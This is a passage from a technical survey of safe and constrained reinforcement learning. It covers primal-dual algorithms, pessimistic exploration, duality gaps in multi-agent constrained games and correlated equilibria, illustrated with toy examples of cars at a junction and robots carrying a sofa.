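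λ ← (1 − ητ)λ + η(C(π) − b), but never below zero.

(The algorithm also sets an upper limit on λ.) In the toy model, the equivalent change is to multiply x and y by 1 − ητ in every step. With η = τ = 0.1, the distance from the solution then falls by 39% over 100 steps.

The damping also shifts the point where the algorithm settles, because the damped multiplier λ is stable when the excess equals τλ rather than zero. For car 1, λ is near 16.7, so τ = 0.001 gives an excess of 0.0167, which nearly doubles the permitted risk. A smaller τ reduces this error but weakens the damping, which forces the learner to take smaller steps. By balancing these effects, Müller and colleagues get strong regret and strong violation of order T^0.93, the first bounds of this kind for an efficient primal-dual algorithm. The bounds are very weak. Over a million episodes, T^0.93 is about 380,000, compared with 1,000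 for √T. Even with a constant factor of one, the run must last more than 100 trillion episodes before the bound rules out the possibility that every episode exceeds the limit by 0.1.

The method works much better in practice than this suggests. On a randomly generated problem with five states, five actions and five steps, its oscillations died down, while the undamped algorithm kept breaking the limit. But the researchers chose the step size and the damping by experiment, because with the theorem's values, any benefit would have taken too many episodes to appear.

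With damping, the current policy approaches the best safe policy, a property called *last-iterate convergence*. Without it, only the average of all past policies does, and those policies may alternate between safe and unsafe. In *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026) stress that people deploy a single policy, for example on a robot, and not an average. For problems with a modest number of states, they show that on the order of ε^(−6) episodes are enough to guarantee a final policy within ε of both the best reward and the constraint limit, down from ε^(−14) in the earlier analysis. With ε = 0.1, and leaving out constants, that is a million episodes instead of 100 trillion.

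### A price with two values

*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* presents CPD-PO (constrained primal-dual policy optimization), which recomputes the Lagrange multiplier in each episode instead of building it up gradually. The algorithm estimates the current policy's cost using the lower ends of the confidence intervals for the costs. If the estimate is within the limit, the multiplier is 0. Otherwise it is (L + 1)/ρ, where L is the number of steps in an episode and ρ is the largest margin by which any policy can meet the limit. Because the multiplier doesn't depend on its earlier values, it can't lag behind the policy.

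With a penalty of (L + 1)/ρ per unit of violation, every unsafe policy scores below R⋆, the reward of the best safe policy. Suppose that one policy exceeds the limit by e and another stays below it by ρ. An agent that follows the first with probability ρ/(ρ + e) and the second otherwise just meets the limit on average, so it earns at most R⋆. The unsafe policy therefore earns at most R⋆(ρ + e)/ρ, which is at most R⋆ + eL/ρ because no episode earns more than L. A penalty of L/ρ per unit cancels any gain from breaking the limit, and the extra 1/ρ puts the unsafe policy at least e/ρ below R⋆.

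With the penalty included, no policy's reward can now exceed R⋆ in any episode. Safe policies can't exceed it by definition, and the penalty brings unsafe policies below it. Shortfalls in different episodes therefore can't cancel out, so a bound on their total also bounds strong regret and strong violation. Both bounds are of order √T. The regret bound grows with 1/ρ, but the violation bound doesn't, because the penalty per unit of excess grows in proportion to the shortfall.

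For car 1, which can avoid all risk by staying at the line, ρ is 0.02 and the high price is 150, nine times the price at which it switches. The agent's payoff can therefore change drastically between episodes, so CPD-PO has to use a policy learner designed for arbitrary changes in reward. CPD-PO also needs to know ρ in advance. Its bound limits the number of bad episodes but not when they occur, so the final policy could still be unsafe.

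### Pessimism about costs

These methods all break the limit while learning, largely because they use optimistic estimates for untested actions. C-UCRL, the algorithm in Zheng and Ratliff's *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (2020), uses the upper end of the confidence interval for both rewards and costs, which makes it optimistic about rewards but pessimistic about costs. If the intervals are correct, any policy that meets the limit with these inflated costs also meets it with the true costs. C-UCRL uses a linear program to choose the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those that meet the limit with the inflated costs.

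A pessimistic algorithm can still explore by trying an untested action with small probability. Suppose car 1 knows that waiting for the second step costs 0.01, but it has never gone immediately and must allow for a cost of 1. It can go immediately with probability 0.01, because 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0199, which is just within the cap. These occasional attempts narrow the confidence interval. When the pessimistic estimate of the cost has fallen to 0.14, the car can go immediately with probability 0.077, and as the estimate approaches 0.04, the probability approaches 1/3. The slack in the starting policy limits how often the car can experiment. If waiting cost 0.019, the car could at first go immediately only about once in a thousand episodes.

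C-UCRL requires known transition probabilities and a safe baseline policy. Zheng and Ratliff have in mind something like a Mars rover whose dynamics are known but whose hazardous terrain is not. C-UCRL stays within the limit throughout with high probability, and its regret is of order T^(3/4), where T counts time steps in one continuous run. Each learning period begins with the baseline policy and then switches to a newly computed policy, which runs for longer in each successive period. The guarantee assumes that the linear program used to compute the new policy always has a solution. Early on it may not, and in practice Zheng and Ratliff keep running the baseline until it does.

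Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, drop the assumption of known transitions and improve the regret to order √T. The agent needs to know a *strictly safe* policy, one that meets the limit by a margin, and that policy's expected cost. An extension removes the need to know the cost. The algorithm, OptPess-LP, follows the safe policy until it has enough data to show that this policy is safe even under pessimistic estimates. It then searches for better policies that are also safe under pessimistic estimates.

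The best safe policy may fail the test for a long time because its pessimistic cost can exceed the limit. OptPess-LP compensates by adding a very large reward bonus for uncertain actions. With this bonus, some mixture of the best policy and the known safe one passes the test and appears to earn at least as much as the best policy actually does.

The initial phase can be long. If d is below 1, it lasts about H⁴S³A/d² episodes, where H, S and A are the numbers of steps, states and actions, and d is the margin of the known policy. For car 1 on a dry road, with two steps, two states, two actions and a margin of 0.01, this is about 2.6 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (*DOPE*, 2021) implemented OptPess-LP and found that it chose the baseline policy for long stretches, so its regret grew linearly for many episodes.

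Their own algorithm, DOPE (Doubly Optimistic and Pessimistic Exploration), adds optimism about the transitions. OptPess-LP plans with the estimated transition probabilities, whereas DOPE can choose the most favourable transition model in the confidence set. DOPE inflates the costs enough to cover uncertainty about the transitions, so the policies it uses still stay within the limit with high probability. The added optimism lowers the regret bound by a factor of √S, and DOPE did much better than OptPess-LP in simulations. Like OptPess-LP, it needs to know a strictly safe policy and that policy's cost in advance. Methods in which several agents take turns to learn can use DOPE as a component.

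### Safety margins that shrink

Often nobody can supply a safe policy. Liu and colleagues also consider an agent that knows only that some policy has an expected cost of c₀, which is below the limit, but not which policy it is. Such an agent has to break the limit sometimes. Their second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, updates the price as if the limit were slightly lower than it is:

λ ← λ + (estimated cost) + εₖ − b, but never below zero,

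where the margin εₖ shrinks like 1/√k over the episodes k. Added up over T episodes, the margins are of order √T, enough to cancel the growing part of the usual violation bound. What remains doesn't depend on T. The regret is still of order √T.

This bounds the net excess, so safe episodes still offset unsafe ones. The constant can also be very large. The agent can't rely on the tightened limit until the margin is smaller than the available slack. The number of episodes this takes has the same form as the length of OptPess-LP's initial phase, again about 2.6 million for car 1.

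With no offsetting, a large total margin isn't enough. The margin has to cover the likely error in each episode separately. Zuo and colleagues achieve this with FlexDOME, which combines a shrinking margin with the damping of Müller and colleagues. They show that the excess in episode t is at most

[error in the policy and the price + bias from the damping − margin]₊.

The margin and the damping both shrink like t^(−1/6), and the margin's constant is large enough that the margin exceeds the errors. Strong violation therefore grows at most logarithmically with T. But the margin lowers reward in every episode, and strong regret is of order T^(5/6), or 100,000 over a million episodes, ignoring constants.

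For rare harms, this margin is far too big. Even with a constant of one, t^(−1/6) stays above the junction's entire cap of 0.02 for about 16 billion episodes. In their experiments, Zuo and colleagues multiplied the theoretical margin by 0.00001 to make the algorithm less conservative. With 20 states, five actions and five steps, the excess stayed close to zero while two competing algorithms oscillated. The experiments support using a shrinking margin, but they don't test the margin for which the guarantee holds.

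### Finding a safer starting point

A known safe policy may have very little slack, even if others have plenty. Let d be the margin of the policy that the agent knows and ρ the largest margin that any policy achieves. In earlier methods, the main term of the regret was of order √T/d or worse. Zuo and Stradi, writing in October 2026, reduce the total to order

√T/ρ + 1/(dρ),

while the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode with high probability. The agent sees only the rewards and costs of the actions it takes. Rewards may change arbitrarily, but costs must vary randomly around fixed averages.

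Their algorithm, MA-OPS (Margin-Adaptive Optimistic Policy Search), first searches for a policy with a larger margin. It estimates the largest possible margin optimistically and the margin of the policy it is testing pessimistically, and stops searching when the pessimistic estimate is at least half the optimistic one. To stay safe during the search, it follows the known policy in most episodes and the untested one with a small probability, chosen as in the example of car 1 above. The new policy then replaces the known one as the starting point for maximising reward.

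With d = 0.001, ρ = 0.02 and T = 1,000,000 episodes, the older expression, √T/d, is 1,000,000. The new one has two terms of 50,000 each, for a total of 100,000. Both figures leave out constants and the size of the problem.

Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm that stays within the limit in every episode can improve on this dependence on T, d and ρ by more than logarithmic factors. The term 1/(dρ) comes from a choice between two promising actions, only one of which is safe. An agent that doesn't know which one is safe must behave in a way that would be safe in both cases, so it can try these actions with a combined probability of only about d/ρ, and it learns very slowly.

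### Limits on each step

Even with zero violation, a limit on an episode's expected total cost allows a risky decision as long as it is rare enough or the rest of the episode is safe.

A *step-wise constraint* applies to each decision separately. If every action must have an expected cost of at most 0.02, car 1 may not go immediately, even occasionally, because that action has an expected cost of 0.04. Its best option is to wait for the second step and earn 0.5, compared with 2/3 under the cap on the whole episode. A step-wise limit isn't always stricter than an episode cap, since this one would allow a total expected cost of 0.04 over two steps.

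*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) defines safe actions by working backwards from the end of the episode. An action is safe if its own expected cost is within the limit and every state it can lead to has at least one safe action. For example, driving onto an icy slope may be harmless in itself, but it is unsafe if the car might then slide to a place where every action is unsafe.

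Their algorithm, SVAE (Safe Variance-Adaptive Exploration), also from October 2026, needs no safe policy in advance, though one must exist. It rules out an action only once the data show that the action is unsafe, either because its cost is too high or because it has led to a state with no safe action. The agent therefore breaks the limit while it learns. The total excess over all steps, without letting safe steps offset unsafe ones, is at most of order H√(SAT), plus a term that hardly depends on T. Regret is also at most of order √T.

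The bound on the excess improves if every action that exceeds the cost limit does so by at least some gap Δ. An agent needs about 1/Δ² attempts to recognise such an action, and if each attempt exceeds the limit by Δ, together they add about 1/Δ to the total excess. The bound then becomes SAH/Δ, ignoring logarithms and the term that hardly depends on T. For car 1, with a gap of 0.02, this bound is 400 for a run of any length, while the general bound passes 400 after 10,000 episodes and reaches 4,000 after a million.

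Rare dangers remain hard to find. If an action leads to a dead end once in a thousand times, the agent needs about a thousand attempts to see it happen. Zuo and colleagues prove that this kind of difficulty unavoidably adds to regret. They also warn against judging safety by how much the observed costs vary, because an action that rarely causes disaster can have a perfect record until the first one. SVAE therefore ignores this variation.

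The table lists what each method must know beforehand. "None" means no excess in any episode, with high probability.

| Method | Known in advance | Regret | Excess over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damped primal-dual (Müller and colleagues) | Largest available margin, or a lower bound | T^0.93 | T^0.93, no offsetting |
| CPD-PO | Largest available margin | √T | √T, no offsetting |
| FlexDOME | Largest available margin, or a lower bound | T^(5/6) | Nearly constant, no offsetting |
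| OptPess-PrimalDual | Cost of some strictly safe policy | √T | Constant, offsetting allowed |
| C-UCRL | Transition probabilities and a safe policy | T^(3/4) | None |
| OptPess-LP and DOPE | Strictly safe policy and its cost | √T | None |
| MA-OPS | Strictly safe policy and an upper bound on its cost | √T | None |
| SVAE | Only that a safe policy exists | √T | √T, no offsetting between steps |

### When another agent is learning too

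These guarantees are for one agent whose costs and transitions follow fixed probabilities. The couriers come close to this if the town gives each firm its own limit of 1.5 van-periods. Courier A's van use depends only on A, and a policy of using only bikes leaves a margin of 1.5 whatever B does. B affects only A's reward, which MA-OPS allows to change arbitrarily. Each firm could therefore run MA-OPS on its own, and if both stayed within their shares every day, the total would never exceed 3. They wouldn't even have to exchange plans. (This is an inference from the assumptions of Zuo and Stradi, who don't study games.)

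The argument fails with a coupled constraint because experiments that are safe separately can be unsafe together, even if they are small and pessimistic. Suppose car 2 always goes in the first step and car 1 in the second. Either car alone can safely experiment by moving 2% of its probability to the other step, which leads to 0.02 expected collisions, exactly the cap. If both do so in the same episode, the expected number is 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 ≈ 0.039, almost twice the cap.

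The cars could agree to use half of the slack each, which keeps the total just below 0.02. But this covers only the first change, and car 2 continues to learn. Car 1's confidence interval narrows with every encounter it observes, regardless of how far car 2's policy might move. If car 2 learns to go in the second step 30% of the time, car 1's original policy leads to 0.3 collisions per encounter, fifteen times the cap. OptPess-LP, DOPE and MA-OPS would fall back on this original policy when in doubt. A reliable fallback would have to meet the stricter Slater condition of Altman and colleagues, which rules out three cars under one cap on all collisions.

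## When do Lagrange multipliers fail for several agents?

For one agent, strong duality means that replacing a constraint with a penalty, weighted by the right Lagrange multiplier, leaves the optimal value unchanged. When several agents randomise independently, a coupled constraint can break strong duality, and there may then be no multiplier that yields their best policy within the constraint. Alatur and colleagues proved this with a two-agent game that can be solved in a few lines.

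### Two robots and a sofa

Suppose two robots carry a sofa along a corridor. On each trip, each robot walks either slowly or fast. Both robots earn the same reward: 3 if both walk slowly, 4 if both walk fast and 2 if their speeds differ. When both walk fast, the sofa scrapes the wall, at a cost of 1. The owner tolerates an average of up to half a scrape per trip. The numbers come from Alatur and colleagues, but the scenario does not.

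Let p and q be the probabilities that the robots walk fast. Since they randomise independently,

reward = 3(1 − p)(1 − q) + 2p(1 − q) + 2(1 − p)q + 4pq = 3 − p − q + 3pq

cost = pq ≤ 1/2.

For a given cost k = pq, the reward is highest when p + q is smallest, which happens when p = q = √k. The reward is then 3 − 2√k + 3k. This falls from 3 at k = 0 to about 2.67 at k = 1/9, then rises to 4.5 − √2, or about 3.09, at the limit k = 1/2. Each robot should therefore walk fast with probability √(1/2), about 0.707.

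This policy is also a constrained Nash equilibrium. Either robot would gain by walking fast more often, but any increase would break the limit. In a *Markov potential game*, one function, the potential, tracks each agent's gain from changing its own policy. Alatur and colleagues prove that in every such game, a policy that maximises the potential within the limit is a constrained Nash equilibrium, because if an agent could gain by switching within the limit, the switch would also raise the potential. For robots with a common reward, the potential is the reward.

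### No price leads to the best policy

With a price λ on scrapes, the Lagrangian is

3 − p − q + 3pq + λ(1/2 − pq).

For a fixed λ, this is linear in p and linear in q, so it always has a maximum at which neither robot randomises. It equals 3 + λ/2 if both walk slowly, 4 − λ/2 if both walk fast, and 2 + λ/2 if their speeds differ, which is never the best. The dual problem is to find the price λ that minimises the largest of these values. That price is λ = 1, where walking slowly and walking fast both give 3.5. The priced problem therefore has a value of 3.5 and the constrained problem a value of 3.09, which leaves a *duality gap* of √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

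At λ = 1, the dual problem has two solutions. If both robots walk slowly, they earn 3 plus a credit of 0.5 for the unused allowance. If both walk fast, they earn 4 minus a penalty of 0.5 for the excess, but they scrape the wall on every trip, twice as often as the owner allows. Someone who solves the dual problem could therefore deploy the unsafe solution. Alatur and colleagues found the same problem in a grid world where two agents had to keep their expected collisions below 0.1. In one solution of the dual problem, the agents collided once in every episode.

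Adjusting the multiplier gradually doesn't help. Suppose the multiplier starts at zero and rises or falls by 0.01 times the excess after each trip, and the robots always choose the best pair of speeds for its current value. They walk fast for about 200 trips, until the multiplier reaches 1, and then alternate between fast and slow trips. Over 10,000 trips they average about 0.51 scrapes per trip, close to the limit, but they never use the policy with probability 0.707.

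That policy is a Nash equilibrium of the game with penalty λ ≈ 1.59, so an algorithm that looks for equilibria rather than the best pair might find it. But a robot randomises only if both speeds are equally good for it, which requires its partner to walk fast with probability 1/(3 − λ). This probability rises with λ, so if the robots scrape the wall too often and the algorithm raises λ, they walk fast even more often in the new mixed equilibrium.

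The gap depends on the limit b. For b between 0 and 1, the dual value is 3 + b, but independent robots can't earn more than 3 until b exceeds 4/9. At b = 0.75, they can earn 3.52, compared with a dual value of 3.75. The gap closes only at b = 0, where the robots are never allowed to both walk fast, and at b = 1, where the limit has no effect.

### One coin instead of two

If the robots toss one coin that both can see, they can both walk slowly on heads and fast on tails. On average, they then earn (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5 and scrape the wall on half of their trips. This correlated policy reaches the dual value without breaking the limit.

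| Policy | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Both always slow | 3 | 0 |
| Both always fast | 4 | 1 |
| Each fast with probability 0.707, independently | 3.09 | 0.5 |
| Each tosses its own fair coin | 2.75 | 0.25 |
| Both follow one fair coin | 3.5 | 0.5 |

A correlated policy can use any probability distribution over the four pairs of speeds. Reward and cost are linear in the probabilities, so the average of two safe distributions is also safe, and the feasible set is convex. In effect, a single controller moves both robots and solves an ordinary constrained MDP, for which strong duality holds.

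Independent robots can produce only joint distributions that are products of each robot's own probabilities. The shared coin's distribution can't be factored this way, since each robot walks fast half the time but their speeds never differ. As with the cars at the junction, averaging the robots' own probabilities can break the limit. The pairs (1, 1/2) and (1/2, 1) both have a cost of 1/2, but their average, (3/4, 3/4), has a cost of 9/16. This non-convexity causes the gap. Alatur and colleagues warn that although solving a cooperative game as one large constrained MDP avoids the gap, the solution may not split into separate policies that the agents can carry out independently.

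*A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) accepts that the duality gap can be nonzero for cooperating agents. It analyses whether the point its algorithm converges to is feasible and how far that point is from the optimum.

### Correlated equilibrium within a limit

Agents with different objectives will follow a common signal only if none of them gains by ignoring it. In a *correlated equilibrium*, the signal recommends an action to each agent, and no agent can gain by replacing its recommended actions with others, for example by walking slowly whenever the signal recommends walking fast. *Finding Correlated Equilibrium of Constrained Markov Game* (Chen, Ma and Zhou, 2022) extends this definition to games with limits. The joint policy must respect every agent's limits, and no agent can gain from a change that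 stays within the limits.

The shared coin passes this test. On heads, a robot that switches to walking fast gets 2 instead of 3. On tails, one that switches to walking slowly gets 2 instead of 4.

*Learning Stationary Correlated Equilibria in Constrained General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) gives an earlier definition, which uses a correlated equilibrium of the penalized game. Chen and colleagues object that such an equilibrium can violate the limits. For instance, at λ = 1, two robots that always walk fast are in equilibrium, because a robot that slowed down would get 2 instead of 4 − 1 = 3.

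Under a limit, it also matters whether agents can modify their actions at random. Suppose each robot independently walks fast with probability 0.6, for a reward of 2.88 and a cost of 0.36. If one robot switched to always walking fast, the cost would rise to 0.6, over the limit of 0.5. Always walking slowly, or swapping the two speeds, would lower its reward, so no fixed rule improves its reward within the limit. But if that robot walks fast with probability 5/6, the cost is exactly 0.5 and the reward rises to 3.07. Checking fixed rules is enough without constraints, but Chen and colleagues prove that it isn't enough with them, so their definition includes random modifications.

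A constraint can also create equilibria by ruling out some profitable changes of policy. For example, the policy with probability 0.707 is stable only because of the cap on scrapes. *Constrained Correlated Equilibria* (Boufous, El-Azouzi and colleagues, 2023) shows that, in one-shot games, such equilibria can lie outside the set of ordinary correlated equilibria.

The main reason to prefer correlated equilibria is that they are easier to compute. Without constraints, a correlated equilibrium is defined by linear inequalities in the probabilities of joint actions, so a linear program can find one. Computing a Nash equilibrium of a general game is *PPAD-complete*. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, such as finding an approximate fixed point of a continuous function. A polynomial-time algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem would give one for every problem in the class.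 Constrained games are at least as hard, since they include games whose constraints rule nothing out. Nash equilibria are easier to compute in some games, such as zero-sum games without constraints.

### How Chen and colleagues use duality

Chen and colleagues recover strong duality by letting only one agent change at a time. They fix a joint policy and consider how much one agent could gain by modifying its own part. The distributions over whole episodes that the agent can produce this way form a convex set, and the Lagrangian is linear in them. The duality gap is therefore zero under the strict Slater condition, in which each agent can meet its limits with a margin whatever the others do. The robots satisfy this condition because either can walk slowly, which leaves a margin of 1/2.

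In the sofa game, if one robot's probability of walking fast is fixed at 0.707, the other robot can get a reward of at most 3.09 within the limit. With a Lagrange multiplier of 1.59, the maximum of the Lagrangian is also 3.09, so there is no duality gap. The gap reappears if both robots can change their policies at once, because the Lagrangian with that multiplier is 3.79 when both walk slowly.

Their algorithm gives each agent a Lagrange multiplier, which starts at zero. In each of T rounds, it adds the constraints, weighted by the multipliers, to the agents' rewards and finds an approximate correlated equilibrium of the resulting unconstrained game. It then updates each multiplier by the usual rule, with a step size of 1/√T and a cap based on the margin. At the end, the algorithm picks one of its T joint policies at random.

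The inner step can use any method for finding unconstrained correlated equilibria. Chen and colleagues use V-learning. Each agent stores one value estimate per state and step, and chooses its actions with a bandit algorithm designed for rewards that may change arbitrarily. V-learning needs no table of joint actions, which would have almost ten million entries per state for ten agents with five actions each.

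V-learning needs about H⁵SA²/ε² samples to get within ε of a correlated equilibrium, where H is the number of steps, S the number of states and A the largest number of actions that any one agent has. The outer loop needs about H⁴/ε² rounds, for a total of order

H⁹SA²/ε⁴.

Chen and colleagues believe this is the first finite-sample bound for constrained Markov games. With ten steps and ε = 0.1, the constraints multiply the number of samples by about a million. The formula also treats the margin ξ as a constant, but in the theorem the number of rounds grows like 1/ξ⁴ when the margin is small. At the junction, where the margin is 0.02, 1/ξ⁴ is 6.25 million.

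According to the theorem, the gain available to each agent and the amount by which the chosen policy exceeds the limits are both at most of order 1/√T + ε, averaged over the random choice of policy. But the bound on the excess fails in the sofa game, which meets all the assumptions. If the inner step always returns the best pair of speeds, about half of the T policies make both robots walk fast, and each of these exceeds the limit by 0.5. The expected excess therefore stays near 0.25 however large T is. The net excess, in which slow rounds offset fast ones, does shrink.

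The robots benefit from the offsetting only if they draw a new round for each trip and draw the same one. The draw then works like the shared coin, with a reward of about 3.51 and a cost of about 0.51 after 10,000 rounds. If each robot draws its own round, the reward falls to about 2.76. In general, the mixture also may not be an equilibrium, because the bound on gains covers only modifications that keep each round's policy within the limits, and an agent could modify the mixture in ways that are safe only on average.

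The guarantee is also incomplete for safe exploration because it covers only the joint policies that the inner step returns. The agents follow other policies while V-learning collects its samples, and the theorem doesn't bound how often those policies violate the constraints.

### When does an equilibrium exist?

*On characterization and existence of constrained correlated equilibria in Markov games* (Ni, Maddux and Kamgarpour, 2025) examines how much the existence of an equilibrium depends on the strict Slater condition. This dependence differs between non-shared and shared constraints.

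Their example with non-shared constraints has two players who each choose action 1 or 2. Both earn a point for the pair (1, 2), where player 1 chooses 1 and player 2 chooses 2, and nothing otherwise. Player 1's constraint requires the pair (1, 1) at least half the time, and player 2's requires (1, 2) at least a third of the time. The players can satisfy both by splitting their time evenly between the two pairs. But player 2 can then double its expected reward by always choosing action 2, which still meets its own constraint but breaks player 1's. Player 2 can gain from a similar switch under every joint policy that meets both constraints, so the game has no constrained correlated equilibrium. It has no constrained Nash equilibrium either, since every such equilibrium is also a correlated one.

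If both constraints applied to both players, the even split would be an equilibrium, because player 2 could no longer reduce the share of (1, 1). Ni and colleagues prove that under shared constraints an equilibrium exists if a weaker condition holds. From any joint policy exactly at a limit, each player must be able to mix all its fixed modifications, with positive weight on each, without breaking a limit. This condition requires no slack, and in one of their examples the constraints allow only one joint policy, which is an equilibrium.

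Some simple cases still fail the weaker condition. Suppose three cars share a cap of 0.02 on the expected number of colliding pairs. Under one joint policy at the cap, cars 2 and 3 go together in 2% of encounters while car 1 always stays at the line. Car 1 can't reduce the number of collisions. If it always went, those encounters would have three colliding pairs instead of one, so mixing in this option with any positive probability exceeds the cap. An equilibrium may still exist, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

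The proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which requires a convex set. The occupancy measures of correlated policies within the limits form a convex set, but those of independent policies generally don't, and Ni and colleagues leave the corresponding result for Nash equilibria open. A theorem by Rosen (1965), which Jordan and Kamgarpour discuss, gives Nash equilibria under shared constraints but assumes that the joint strategies form a convex set, which they don't in the sofa game. This difficulty doesn't arise in potential games with finitely many states and actions. Whenever some policy satisfies the limits, one of the policies that do maximizes the potential, and that policy is an equilibrium.

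An equilibrium can exist and still be hard to find. Ni and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Bernasconi and co-authors that constrained correlated equilibria are intractable to compute when each player has its own coupled constraints. It is also unknown whether they are tractable when the constraints are shared. This limits the claim by Chen and colleagues that their notion is computable in polynomial time, at least for games that don't meet the strict Slater condition.

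### Methods that keep the multiplier

Feng, Dorothy and Fu (2025), in *Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint*, return to multipliers for the class of games in which Alatur and colleagues found the gap. They state that strong duality holds under the strict Slater condition. This can't be true for agents who randomise independently, because the sofa game satisfies the condition and has a duality gap of 0.41. The proof assumes that the possible distributions over episodes form a convex set, which is true only if the agents may correlate their actions.

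Feng and colleagues' algorithm resembles that of Chen and colleagues, except that it uses one multiplier and, in each round, looks for a Nash equilibrium of the game with the multiplier's penalty included. The bound on what an agent could gain by deviating, averaged over the rounds, doesn't depend on the faulty result. The bound on the violation has the same problem as before. Its proof compares the multiplier with a reference value that changes from round to round, but relies on an inequality that holds only for a fixed value. Feng and colleagues also propose giving later rounds more weight in the final draw, but this makes no difference in the sofa game because the robots still alternate.

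Their work includes a useful test for the strict Slater condition. For each agent, the test solves a zero-sum game in which all the other agents act as a single opponent trying to make the cost as high as possible. The agent's margin is the threshold minus the value of this game. The margin is 0.5 for each robot and negative for three cars under one cap, which fail the condition.

The method of Feng and colleagues needs about 1/ε⁵ samples. *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Jordan, Barakat and He, 2024) presents a method without multipliers that needs the same order of samples. Each agent changes its policy in small steps and stays within a slightly modified version of the constraint set. The agents must start from a feasible policy, which the method of Feng and colleagues doesn't require.

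In *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Constrained Markov Games*, Das and colleagues (2025) pursue a weaker goal. The agents solve the priced game, simulate rewards and costs over a fixed horizon, update the multiplier and repeat. Das and colleagues prove that the sequence of solutions forms a *nonstationary* Nash solution of the constrained game, in which the agents' policies change over time. In the sofa game, one such sequence alternates between fast and slow trips, averaging a reward of 3.5 and a cost of 0.5, and neither robot gains by leaving it. Without a coin, the robots coordinate through the trip number, which both know. The cost limit holds only in the long run, so the robots still scrape the wall on every fast trip, and anyone who stops the process and keeps the latest policy may get the unsafe one.

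A follow-up, *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Locally Constrained Markov Games*, gives each agent its own multipliers and its own constraints, which may depend on what the other agents do. The solution is again a nonstationary equilibrium.

UCB-CSAPO, the algorithm of Ding and colleagues, also uses a multiplier, but its proof doesn't need one that gives the constrained and penalized problems the same value. The drift argument needs only a pair of plans that stays below the limit by some margin, and the regret bound only a benchmark pair that respects the limit. With an additive limit, each player's part of the benchmark has the same cost whatever the other player does. This isn't true in the sofa game, where a benchmark robot that walks fast with probability 0.707 is within the limit beside a similar partner, but its cost rises to 0.707 beside one that always walks fast. The term weighted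 by the multiplier in the regret bound could then grow in proportion to the number of episodes.

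## How can agents explore safely by taking turns?

Alatur and colleagues avoid the duality gap by updating one agent at a time instead of solving the joint problem. While the other agents hold their policies fixed, the updating agent faces an ordinary constrained MDP, where strong duality holds and single-agent methods for safe exploration apply. Taking turns also prevents accidents in which two cars try changes at the same time that would each have been safe alone. Their algorithm, CA-CMPG (Coordinate Ascent for Constrained Markov Potential Games), requires a potential game.

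The agents start from a joint policy that meets the limit. In each round, every agent works out its best reply within the limit, assuming the others keep their current policies. The agents then compare gains, and only the one with the largest gain switches policy. If no gain exceeds ε/2, they stop.

We can work through this method with the two cars at the junction. Each car earns points only for its own crossing, so the sum of their rewards is a potential function. Both cars start by waiting at the line.

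| Round | Car 1's gain | Car 2's gain | Change adopted | Expected collisions afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Car 1 always goes at once | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.51 | Car 2 goes at once with probability 0.02, otherwise in the second step | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | None | 0.02 |

In round 1, the two gains are equal, so the algorithm breaks the tie arbitrarily. The winner ends up with 1 point and the other car with 0.51, so a selfish car has a reason to overstate its gain, and nothing in the method prevents this.

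The search ends at a constrained Nash equilibrium, though not always the best one. If the two sofa robots both start out walking slowly, the search stops immediately with a reward of 3, because a robot that speeds up alone gets only 2. The best policy within their limit earns 3.09.

### Why the search ends

Let n be the number of agents and H the number of steps in an episode. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, so no change of policy can raise an agent's reward by more than H. Now take any joint policy π and turn the starting policy into π by switching one agent at a time. Each switch changes the potential Φ by exactly as much as it changes that agent's own reward, so after n switches

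Φ(π) ≤ Φ(start) + nH.

Some of the joint policies along the way may break the limit, but this doesn't matter because the potential is also defined for unsafe policies.

Each change that the agents adopt raises the potential by more than ε/2, so they make fewer than nH/(ε/2) = 2nH/ε changes. For two cars, two steps and ε = 0.1, this bound is 80, although the run above needed only two changes. When the agents stop, none of them has found a reply that gains more than ε/2. The solver may miss the best reply by up to ε/2, so no agent can gain more than ε within the limit.

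### How an unsafe policy can trap the search

This argument holds only if every adopted policy stays within the limit, with no tolerance. Suppose the robots' solver accepts costs up to 0.02 above the cap of 0.5 scrapes per trip. Robot 2 walks fast with probability 0.72, and robot 1 always walks slowly. Robot 1 then switches to walking fast with probability 0.72, which raises the reward from 2.28 to 3.12 and the cost from zero to 0.518. To get back within the limit, one robot would have to lower its probability of walking fast to 0.694, which would reduce the reward to 3.09. Since the algorithm adopts only changes that raise an agent's reward, it stops here, and the robots continue to exceed the limit.

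The agents could instead accept a lower reward to return to safety. But the potential could then fall as well as rise, and the proof would no longer rule out the agents cycling through the same policies. Sometimes no single agent can restore safety on its own, as when three cars under one cap all go at once.

### Learning the transitions

CA-CMPG assumes that the agents know the transition probabilities. In a second version, CA-CMPG-E, they know only the rewards and costs, and they have to learn the rest from samples. The solver must now come within ε/4 of the best safe reply. The agents also have to estimate the gains, so they run the current joint policy and each proposed change for

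M = (32H²/ε²) log(32n²H/(εδ))

episodes and average the rewards, where δ is the allowed probability that the whole method fails.

With this many episodes, each average is within ε/8 of the true value. An estimated gain is the difference between two averages, so its error is at most ε/4. An estimated gain above ε/2 therefore means a true gain above ε/4, and the maximum number of rounds doubles to 4nH/ε. When the agents stop, the best replies they have found gain at most 3ε/4, and the solver's error raises this bound to ε.

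For the two cars, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, M is about 139,000 encounters. The cars test three policies in each of up to 160 rounds, so they may need 67 million encounters just to compare policies. Because one unsafe reply can trap the search, each run of the solver must fail with probability at most εδ/(8n²H), which is about 0.00008 here.

### Samples from a simulator

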